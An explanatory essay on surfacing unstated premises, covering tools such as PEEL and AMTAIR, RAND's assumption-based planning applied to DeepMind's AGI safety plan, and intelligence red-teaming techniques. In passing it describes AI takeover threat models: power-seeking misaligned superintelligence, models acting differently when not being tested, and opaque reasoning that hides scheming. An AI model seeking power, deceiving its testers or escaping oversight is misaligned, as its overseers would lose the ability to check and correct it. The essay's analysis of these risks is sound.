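|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Factual | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
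| Causal | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests most often left out values and definitions, perhaps because they thought these were obvious. Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments than optimists, with an average of 5.85 premises against 5.47. But the share of premises that the models identified as unstated was almost the same for both groups once Koçak and colleagues controlled for topic and the speaker's background.

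### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

PEEL paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker. It classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and found 12,761 root divergences among them.

In the last two columns of the table, causal premises and forecasts make up 39% of the premises but 66% of the roots. Factual premises account for only half as many roots as they would if guests disagreed equally about every type of premise. So the guests mostly agree on the current facts, and disagree about how AI works and what it will do. Causal premises deserve the closest attention from anyone looking for hidden disagreements, because they are the largest source of roots and guests leave a third of them unstated. Guests nearly always state their forecasts, by contrast.

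Values seem to matter less, at 11% of the roots. But people rarely state their values, so a method based on transcripts could miss disagreements about them. Koçak and colleagues reply that PEEL recovers unstated values, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts debated for months, also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. PEEL can detect conflicts of values, which made up 30% of the roots in the debate over AI companionship. However, as Koçak and colleagues note, LeCun and Yampolskiy surely both regard human extinction as unacceptable, yet neither extracted chain contains that premise. If the models can leave out such an obvious value, they could also leave out a contested one, such as how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI.

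The same models also grouped arguments that rely on the same causal story, producing 38 optimistic stories about existential risk and 32 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic story, found in 14 arguments, is that a misaligned superintelligence will seek power and push humanity aside. Six arguments rely on the optimistic story that AI has no drive to dominate or survive, because people design it, whereas human drives come from evolution. Comparing these two stories shows that the optimistic one depends on an unstated premise, that such drives can arise only through evolution. The most common optimistic story, found in ten arguments, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Since the interviews go back to 2018, some of those guests may have been talking about systems far weaker than today's.

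### How well people checked the results

Two doctoral students learned PEEL's rules and extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves. They then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 extracted chains and thought PEEL had missed some arguments. Koçak and colleagues repeated the check with output from June 2026, and both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. Neither student found anything made up.

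This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The students judged chains that the models had written, and it is easier to accept a reasonable chain than to arrive at it independently. They worked from the models' summaries, so they would not have noticed if a summary had distorted the interview. The second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, so it may overstate how well PEEL does on new material.

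The students checked the extraction of arguments but not the comparison between speakers. For the comparison, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both worker models found 74% of the divergences in the final list, and they placed 60% in exactly the same premises. In 73% of cases, both matched the final decision about which divergences were roots. The agreement is decent, but models can make the same mistake, as they may have with the first root between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The broad pattern in the table is therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison.

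### Testing a proposed premise with logic

PEEL uses language models to judge whether an argument is coherent. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) instead uses a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements is consistent.

Their system has four steps:

1. A language model receives a premise and a claim, and writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other.
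2. A parser turns each sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, and another program turns the diagram into a logical formula.
3. The system treats phrases with similar enough meanings as the same. "A tiger is walking" then counts as support for "a tiger is moving".
4. The solver combines the premises with the denial of the claim. If the combination is inconsistent, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested this on two collections. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), each item has a reason, a claim and two candidate premises, only one of which supports the claim. The other, ANLI, consists of short stories with the middle missing. On ARCT items where the claim should follow, the solver confirmed that it did in 28% of cases with no added premise, 29% with the correct premise from the collection, and 56% with three statements written by the model. On ANLI the figures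 were 50%, 52% and 72%.

The generated statements clearly helped the solver, but the low score for ARCT's own premises suggests that the solver misses most good arguments written in ordinary language. These scores also don't count false approvals, so a solver that approved every argument would have scored 100%.

*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) reports less favorable results from a later test of the method. The solver had to choose between the two candidate premises in each of 444 ARCT items. It gave both premises the same verdict in 87% of cases and chose correctly in 7%. Counting a tie as half right, it scored 51%, which is about chance. The paper's improved version scored 54%. A language model that estimated how strongly one text implies another, with no logic step, scored 70%. So translating arguments into logic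 currently lowers accuracy, though it lets a person inspect the formulas behind each verdict.

In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told a language model whether the claim followed from the premise or contradicted it, and asked only for the missing steps. A solver then labeled each pair of statements, taken from short argumentative texts, as support, contradiction or neither. Its accuracy rose from 43% with no added steps to 51% with one and 56% with four; guessing would give 33%. This does not show that the system can tell good arguments from bad ones, because the model was given the answer before it wrote the steps.

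One of their examples also shows why a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better reconstruction. The argument is that landfills produce a lot of odour, so they are a bad way to handle trash. When asked for one missing premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is probably close to what the author meant. When asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. The longer chain attributes claims about decomposition, gases and health to an author who may have objected only to the smell.

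### From an essay to a probability network

The prototype *AMTAIR* (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) also adds probabilities. A language model first identifies the events in a text and which of them influence which others. The system then generates a question for each probability it needs, and the model answers from the text where it can. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes. *AMTAIR* produced a network of 23 events and 29 connections from Carlsmith's essay on power-seeking AI.

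A network like this could show which premises matter most to the final probability, but any mistake in the extraction affects that probability. A small example in the project's documentation contains such a mistake. According to the source text, artificial general intelligence will probably lead to an intelligence explosion, which could produce power-seeking systems, and "without solved alignment" these would pose an existential risk. The model's diagram runs from general intelligence through the explosion and power-seeking to existential risk, but it leaves out the stated premise about whether alignment is solved.

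The numbers also need checking. In a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, *AMTAIR* lists a 20% chance of rain, a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on if it rains, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the sprinkler is on is therefore 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. But the output gives 0.322 for wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler. Since 0.448 is roughly right for wet grass, the two figures seem to have been swapped. A simple consistency check would catch this in a network of three events, and the same check is even more important in a network of 23.

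Authors rarely give all the probabilities a network needs. *AMTAIR* fills the gaps by assuming as little as possible, which for a yes-or-no event with no other information means 50%. An author who left a premise unstated because it seemed obvious might have put it at 99%, although the documentation describes the 50% default as conservative. The project has also left full validation of its conversion from words to numbers for future work. For now, using the diagram as a list of questions for the author is safer than relying on the final probability.

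### Premises the speaker might reject

The landfill example is harmless, but a model can do the same thing to someone's views on AI. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio on whether automation will hurt workers. PEEL finds four root divergences, three of which rest on premises Dalio did not state. One is that a situation requires emergency intervention if it harms many people, even if it benefits the average person. That fits his conclusion that automation's effects on workers are an emergency. But nobody asked him whether he accepts it as a general principle, and he might not, since many policies he supports could harm a lot of people while benefiting the average person.

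Pastor and Oostdijk warn that anyone who fills in a speaker's premises risks creating a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to attack. Asking the speaker is the best protection. If that isn't possible, the critic can ask a language model for several ways to complete the argument and for the passage that supports each.

An argument can usually be completed in more than one way, so it is useful to generate several completions. Feng and Hunter illustrate this with the claim that a large insect recently escaped from a spiderweb. The premise that webs tear when trapped prey escapes supports the claim, but the insect may have been small, or the wind may have torn the web. A solver can show that the claim follows from the premise about webs tearing, but not that this premise is true or that the speaker had it in mind. Even the associated conditional would pass the solver's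 check.

People also disagree about how to complete an argument. Pastor and Oostdijk compare their tweets with six earlier collections of enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated parts. In one collection, annotators wrote the missing premises in their own words, and their answers shared only 32% of their words. Some of that difference is just phrasing, but it's still hard to say what a model's answer should match. Another collection avoids this problem by deleting sentences from students' essays, which gives more than 40,000 examples with a known answer. But the students had thought those sentences worth writing, so they may be quite unlike the premises that people leave out. Pastor and Oostdijk instead kept their annotators' disagreements, and found in early experiments that models trained on them detected enthymemes better than models trained on the majority's answer. The gains were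 largest for the tweets that people found hardest to agree on.

Koçak and colleagues hope that PEEL will help the public and policymakers follow the debate. They tested whether trained coders accept the extracted arguments, but not whether the arguments help readers reason better. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans that gives some reason to think they could. When the slogans only implied contestable claims, such as that the Left would introduce property taxes, voters mostly didn't challenge them. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people resisted them at once and found them implausible. So stating a hidden premise can make people more critical of it. But they might be just as critical of a true premise, or of one that a model had invented.

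## Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding what a plan takes for granted about the future and preparing in case that is wrong. A plan gives a critic more evidence of unstated premises than an argument does, because people's decisions show what they expect to happen. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, began developing the method for the US Army in 1987, when the Army was trying to plan its doctrine 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. RAND thought trends were a poor guide over such a long period, and the collapse of the Soviet Union soon made them a poor guide over short periods too.

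### The five steps

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan.
2. Identify the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider.
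3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if the organisation would prefer that.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes warm weather and a working car. A rain forecast that morning is a signpost. Repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The plan also depends on the guest liking seafood, an assumption the planner may never notice, though asking the guest would settle it.

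The book replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which is clearer because RAND's sense of "important" is narrow. The Army's planners assumed the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a lot of money preparing to do so. But its plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in RAND's sense. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plans made little sense without it.

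In the second step, planners list what could happen, without trying to predict what will. They can rank the assumptions by risk, roughly importance multiplied by chance of failing, and drop the lowest if the list is too long. Dewar and colleagues advise against dropping many. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the less plausible ways for that to change.

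A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. In an example Dewar and colleagues take from a book by Peter Schwartz, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in a North Atlantic gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35%. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and prices might collapse. For a signpost, Shell's planners worked out what sort of people would lead a Soviet opening to the West. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his adviser in 1985. Shell had meanwhile hedged by cutting the platform's cost and declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. The story is impressive, but it doesn't include a count of the signposts that proved useless.

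Few organisations have the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once. To decide which ones can wait, planners ask whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to work. If there will be no warning, they ask whether they could still act in time after the failure. An action can wait only if the answers show there will be enough time. For example, safety research that takes five years can't wait for a signpost that gives one year's notice.

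### Reading assumptions off a plan

Organisations seldom write down everything they assume. To find the unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is informative because an army could sensibly do the opposite, so a critic can ask what would have to be true for this choice to be right. A statement like "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful, since no army would aim for the worst. To show that a plan relies on an unstated assumption, the critic collects evidence on where the plan depends on it, how the plan would suffer if it were false, and whether the planners discuss what they would do in that case.

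RAND later made this more systematic. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed examined the Army's concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. They split the documents into statements about the world and actions the Army would take, mostly by searching for the word "will", which appeared over 470 times in the main document. "Therefore" appeared only five times, and they then tried to supply the missing ones by linking each action to a statement about the world that would justify it.

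An action with no stated reason pointed to an implicit assumption. For instance, the Army planned better measures against friendly fire but did not explain why. Dewar and colleagues suggested the plan assumed that it would become harder to tell friend from foe on a thinly occupied battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer such deaths. Statements about the world with no matching action also helped, because they showed where the Army still had decisions to make.

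The search produced 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones. Dewar and colleagues checked the implicit assumptions with the people responsible for the concept, who agreed that it rested on them. The Army then sent the full list to 36 planning units, and 30 replied. Reviewers rejected several of the acknowledged assumptions, including that the Army can always force an enemy to fight. They said this was sometimes but not always true. The same objection applies to the premise "whatever is smarter than its controllers escapes their control". The reviewers also proposed about three dozen more implicit assumptions, which RAND treated as candidates until the concept's developers could confirm them.

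### Army 21

RAND first used the method on Army 21, the 30-year planning effort. Its researchers read the documents for a proposed new doctrine, interviewed the doctrine's writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The 1993 report lists nine of these as examples, and Dewar and colleagues write that, in retrospect, only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important. One was that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons with any enemy.

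This is RAND's most striking evidence that unstated assumptions deserve special attention, but it is a judgment about a few examples from one plan. The comparison also favours implicit assumptions. The researchers could copy explicit assumptions from the documents whether or not they mattered, but they had to look for implicit ones and had little reason to record trivial ones, such as that soldiers need food.

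To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess the Army's role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. One question was whether the United Nations had become cohesive and strong enough to enforce sanctions. The experts saw one another's questions and revised their own, and 14 finished all three rounds. All of the experts worked at RAND, almost half of them as Army officers on assignment, so the exercise could easily have missed changes that outsiders would have thought of.

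The researchers matched the questions to the list and chose four vulnerable assumptions. For each, workshop participants imagined a world in which it had failed and looked for signposts and actions. Signposts were easy to find for the failure of long-range weapons, since countries demonstrate new countermeasures some time before they can use them. They were much harder to find for the United Nations taking over America's role as world policeman, since even several peacekeeping missions in a row would not show that it had done so.

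The same exercise could help in a dispute about AI. Each side would write ten yes-or-no questions about the world of 2050 and would have to guess from the answers whether people were still in control. A question that only one side thought to ask would point to something the other side takes for granted.

### Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers misuse and misalignment. The paper suits RAND's method because it lists five core assumptions and explains how each affects the plan. Its summary lists only four, leaving out the assumption that developers will keep building AI in broadly the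 current way.

The first two columns of the table below summarise the plan, except in the last row, which is an inference. The other columns draw on the plan in places, but the signposts and most of the hedges are illustrative.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What would break it | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep to the current approach, based on learning, search and more computing power and data | Safety measures built for today's training methods | Progress stalls, or a different approach takes over | A system that barely uses learning matches the best models on broad tests | Theory that applies however a system is built |
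| AI will not stop improving once it matches the best people | Using AI to help people supervise AI | A lasting plateau at the level of the best people | Scores on many tasks level off near the best human scores despite more computing power | Keep expert human reviewers, who could then do more of the supervision |
| The date of AGI is uncertain and could be as early as 2030 | Preferring measures that developers can apply quickly | Strong evidence that AGI is decades away | Years without progress on long, complex tasks | Fund some slower, more basic research |
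| Automated research could make AI progress accelerate | Using AI to speed up safety research | Automation brings little acceleration | AI does most of a lab's research, but progress stays steady | Train enough human safety researchers to manage without automation |
| General capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort put in | Finding flaws by testing as models improve, and leaving the most advanced risks for later | A large, sudden gain across many tasks | After a small increase in inputs, a model can reliably do many unrelated tasks that earlier models could not | Wider safety margins and restricted access until testing is complete |
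| *Inferred:* Google will delay or withhold a model if its safety measures are not ready | Every decision that should follow from a failed test | Pressure from competitors or investors | Google releases a model before finishing its safety tests, or after it fails them | Help others prepare, for example by fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure |

Not every failed assumption would be dangerous. Shah and colleagues note that if progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the risks it addresses. The second, third and fourth assumptions mostly concern possible developments that the plan prepares for. If these didn't happen, DeepMind would have wasted some effort and neglected some long-term research but would face little extra danger. This resembles the Army's preparations to fight alongside allies. The failure of the fifth assumption, approximate continuity,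 could be more dangerous because it could bring on risks that the plan deliberately leaves for later, such as those from superintelligence. A change of approach could also be serious, and Shah and colleagues say that they would then have to rethink the plan fundamentally.

Approximate continuity allows fast progress, as long as the inputs grow fast too. It also allows some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues describe one way the assumption could fail. Someone outside the company could discover a technique that makes a model already in use much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Whether progress will be continuous is part of the dispute over takeoff speed.

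The plan also relies on two assumptions outside its core five. One is that dangerous capabilities will arise in leading models built by a few central developers. If they came from combining parts that anyone could reproduce, protecting a single model would not block access to them. The other is that AI will speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, at least at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments. If AI sped up capabilities research much more, the safety measures would fall behind. A developer could watch for this by comparing how much time AI saves its researchers in each area.

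The plan contains at least one signpost. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that a system's goals will drift as it learns during use, because models in early 2025 seemed too weak at this kind of learning. They recommend monitoring this ability so that developers notice when the risk becomes more plausible. The signpost is incomplete without a threshold, because people can agree that models have improved but disagree about whether they have improved enough to matter.

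"AGI arrives" is a poor signpost unless people agree beforehand on a test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the plan, disagreed. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Financial Times* story, he still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

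### The assumption about Google

The assumption in the last row of the table comes from asking what justifies the plan's actions. DeepMind will test models for dangerous capabilities, add protections, and then try to break those protections. These tests reduce risk only if Google acts on bad results, even when that means falling behind a competitor. Shah and colleagues leave governance outside the plan's scope. They warn that a reckless developer could make other companies' restraint pointless, but this warning doesn't cover whether Google itself would act on bad results.

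RAND distinguishes implicit assumptions that planners have not recognised from those they have suppressed, such as the Army's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. The assumption that a company will act on its own safety tests may also be suppressed, because it is awkward for employees to write that their employer might ignore the results. By the standard RAND applied to Force XXI, it remains a candidate assumption until the planners confirm that they rely on it.

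The assumption seems vulnerable. In September 2026 Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the plan, published an essay with the DeepMind Institute on keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable so people can check it for scheming and deception. According to 凤凰网科技, they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentives to improve transparency. Google faces competitive pressure too.

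Possible signposts for Google are harder to interpret. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which has raised fears that the team will lose access and independence. The move might weaken the team, or the team might do the same work from a different department. If Google released a model that had failed its safety tests, that would be much clearer evidence, but by then it could be too late to hedge. Early signposts are often ambiguous, so it makes sense to choose several and decide in advance how many would justify action.

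### From plans to arguments

RAND's test for an assumption is whether planners would have to change the plan if the assumption failed. The equivalent for an argument is the denial test, which checks whether the conclusion still follows without the premise. The two tests can give different results for the same assumption. The possibility of AGI by 2030 affects which safety research DeepMind chooses, but an argument that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe does not need to assume it.

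A plan also has to deal with every serious threat, whereas an argument for catastrophe needs only one route that works. Showing that approximate continuity is false would therefore undermine DeepMind's plan, but it wouldn't prove that a catastrophe will follow. The argument for catastrophe could still be right even if continuity is true, because people could gradually hand over control to systems that never improved suddenly.

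The first step works well on arguments and resembles the key assumptions check that intelligence analysts use. An arguer's recommendations can serve as a plan's actions. Someone who wants a pause in AI development must assume that it would do more good than harm. Someone who wants to regulate only present uses must assume that there will be time to regulate later ones. Neither assumption follows from a claim about how likely a catastrophe is.

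Signposts also apply to arguments when the premise is about the future. LeCun's unstated premise is that defences will arrive in time, and a signpost against it would be a widening gap between the time AI takes to find serious software flaws and the time people take to fix them. A signpost against the premise that AI systems will pursue conflicting goals despite people's wishes would be several generations of more capable models that reliably accept correction, even in tests they cannot recognise as tests. Both sides would have to name their signposts in advance, or each could explain away whatever happened.

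Shaping actions change the world without changing the argument. If a warning about AI leads people to build better defences, the premise that nobody will act becomes false, and the predicted catastrophe may not happen. The warning may still have been sound advice, so it helps to check whether a forecast of catastrophe already allows for people's response to it. The closest equivalent to a hedge is working out in advance what would still follow if a premise failed. For example, if AI turned out not to seek power, people could still lose control by delegating to it.

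### Evidence that the method works

Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either without a competing plan to compare it with. They judged assumption-based planning by whether planners found it useful, and by that standard called it a success because Army planners in doctrine and personnel had used it. They considered its value outside the Army promising but undecided. By 2002 planners had also applied it in the other American armed services, at least two foreign militaries, universities and private companies.

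Planners finding a method useful is weak evidence that it prevents surprises. Wang and colleagues found that people can dislike argument maps even when the maps help them, and planners could also like a method that does little for their plans. Adoption by many organisations is weak evidence for the same reason, and some of them may have adopted the method because RAND recommended it.

Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000 he told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so, and Dewar describes it as neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. In the Army 21 work, the Army addressed the assumption about America's lead in long-range weapons in its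 doctrine after it was pointed out. The lead then became more secure, so the change was never tested.

These cases are decent evidence that outsiders can find load-bearing assumptions that planners have missed. They are much weaker evidence that finding these assumptions improves results, because nobody knows how the same organisations would have done with an ordinary review. Researchers could run a controlled test by giving many teams the same plan and randomly assigning half to use the method and half to spend the same time on an ordinary review. With old plans whose outcomes the teams did not know, researchers could count how many of the assumptions that later failed each group had identified. They would also have to count false alarms, since a team could catch every failure by listing hundreds of assumptions.

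## Red-team audits of premises

Dewar's cases suggest that outsiders can see assumptions that planners miss. In a premise audit, people who did not write an argument try to find and attack its unstated premises. Intelligence agencies have a lot of practice at this. After the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures, agencies on both sides of the Atlantic adopted "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for making an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. A 2004 American law made these techniques compulsory, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*).

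### The key assumptions check

The technique closest to the subject of unstated premises is the key assumptions check. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide for analysts, recommends it at the start of a project or before a group commits to a judgment. It has four steps:

1. Write down the current line of reasoning where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for it to hold.
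3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises the conclusion can't do without, and note what would undermine each of them.

Another guide, also titled *Key Assumptions Check*, follows a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. The guide's method is to bring outsiders into the group and sort the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

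The argument "Today's AI models passed their safety tests, so the next ones will be safe" depends on the premises that the tests cover the ways a model could do serious harm, that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them, and that the next models will resemble today's. The argument "Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so building one will be a catastrophe" depends on the premises that nobody will find out how in time, that a system nobody knows how to align will be badly misaligned, and that people will be unable to contain it. A group could list all six premises in a few minutes, but deciding which are supported takes much longer.

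The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the check with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when police were looking for a lone white man with military training in a white van. The killers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. The primer treats the white van as only a possibility, which would have helped. But it rates the premise that the sniper was acting alone as highly likely, because most earlier snipers had. So even in an example chosen with hindsight, the check casts little doubt on a false premise. People look at a premise once it is listed, but they judge it using the same background beliefs that made it seem obvious.

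There seems to be no published controlled experiment on the key assumptions check itself. The case for it rests on common sense and on evidence about related techniques.

### Devil's advocacy and competing teams

In devil's advocacy, a group assigns one person to argue against its conclusion. The advocate picks the premises that look weakest, searches for evidence the group has overlooked or explained away, and presents the best case for a different conclusion. Management researchers call the use of competing teams dialectical inquiry. A second team builds a full rival case from opposite premises, and the two teams then debate.

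Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments on both methods in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people an expert's recommendation with no critique. Dialectical inquiry did not show the same clear advantage. An experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) is more relevant to premise audits because it scored the quality of the assumptions that groups surfaced as well as the quality of their recommendations. Both methods scored higher than ordinary consensus-seeking discussion on both measures, and dialectical inquiry scored highest on assumptions. The consensus-seeking groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

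The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing a role could replace real disagreement. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), she and two colleagues compared groups with a member who sincerely held a minority view to groups with an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent did more to stimulate good solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the advocate was known to believe what she was arguing. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

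These results are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. An organisation whose members all agree may have to assign the role, but people auditing an argument about AI catastrophe don't need to, because many well-informed people sincerely reject any given conclusion.

Sincere opponents have unstated premises of their own. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military strength. Most of its members were chosen because they took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. They were right that CIA analysts sometimes assumed Soviet leaders thought like American ones. But when they found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Many of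 their fears turned out to be exaggerated. Team B was good at finding the CIA's unstated premises but didn't examine its own carefully, and nobody had the job of auditing them.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out. The leader uses the combined list to strengthen the plan. Because everyone is assuming the project failed, people can mention weaknesses without seeming disloyal.

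To audit an argument, the group imagines that its conclusion has proved false and explains how that happened. Someone who expects a catastrophe would start from "It is 2050, superintelligent AI has existed for 15 years, and people are still in control." Someone who expects no catastrophe would start from "It is 2050, and people lost control ten years ago." Each explanation will usually contradict some premise of the argument. If the first person writes "AI systems turned out to care about what their developers wanted, and the remaining faults were small", the original argument must have assumed that small faults in a system's goals would not stay small.

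Experiments on "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) measured how many reasons people gave for an outcome and of what kind, but could not show whether the reasons were correct. Klein cited them in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. In the experiments, the effect came from treating the outcome as certain, and placing it in the past added little. A premortem on an argument should therefore state flatly that the conclusion is false, without needing to imagine a future date when this has been discovered.

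Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) ran a more direct test, in which they gave students a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. That is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but the study could not show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

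A premortem can also inflate probability estimates. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they consider its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In a pair of experiments that Mandel and colleagues describe, students' estimates for terrorism by Al Qaeda and terrorism by anyone else added up to an average of 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. A premortem splits an outcome into parts in the same way, so a sceptic who has just written down nine ways that people could lose control of AI may come away too worried. A pessimist who lists ways that things could go well may make the opposite error. It is safer to use the list for finding premises than for setting a probability.

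### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Researchers have tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) more carefully than the other structured techniques. In ACH, an analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst discards evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative scores, and favors the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero.

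Mandel and colleagues show how this method can fail badly. If one hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the second wins, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support the first. The method relies on the unstated premise that evidence for a hypothesis doesn't count. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this premise comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white" but that no number of white ones proves it. Few hypotheses about particular events can be refuted by a single observation. For example, nothing observed in 2026 could refute outright the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

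The experiment randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to train in ACH and then use it, or to use whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 features was in each tribe. The Dengo were the largest tribe, with 45% of the population. If the features are treated as independent, the man is most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%, compared with 31% for a Dengo.

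The ACH group was better at judging which evidence was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, helped far more than ACH training and cut the average error by 61%.

The experiment used a single artificial puzzle, and the analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience. The puzzle gave them all the information they needed, so the experiment didn't test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses or premises they would otherwise have missed. Still, ACH ought to have passed a test like this. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in non-analysts but not in analysts.

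Evidence from real intelligence work is thinner. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) describes a RAND pilot study based on interviews with practitioners and a limited sample of intelligence reports. The minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest. However, the analysts who chose to use the techniques may already have been more careful or had broader questions to answer, and the researchers did not check whether the reports turned out to be right. Although the techniques are meant to expose assumptions, some of the reports that used them did not show readers the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique. Artner and colleagues drew no definitive conclusion and called for controlled experiments.

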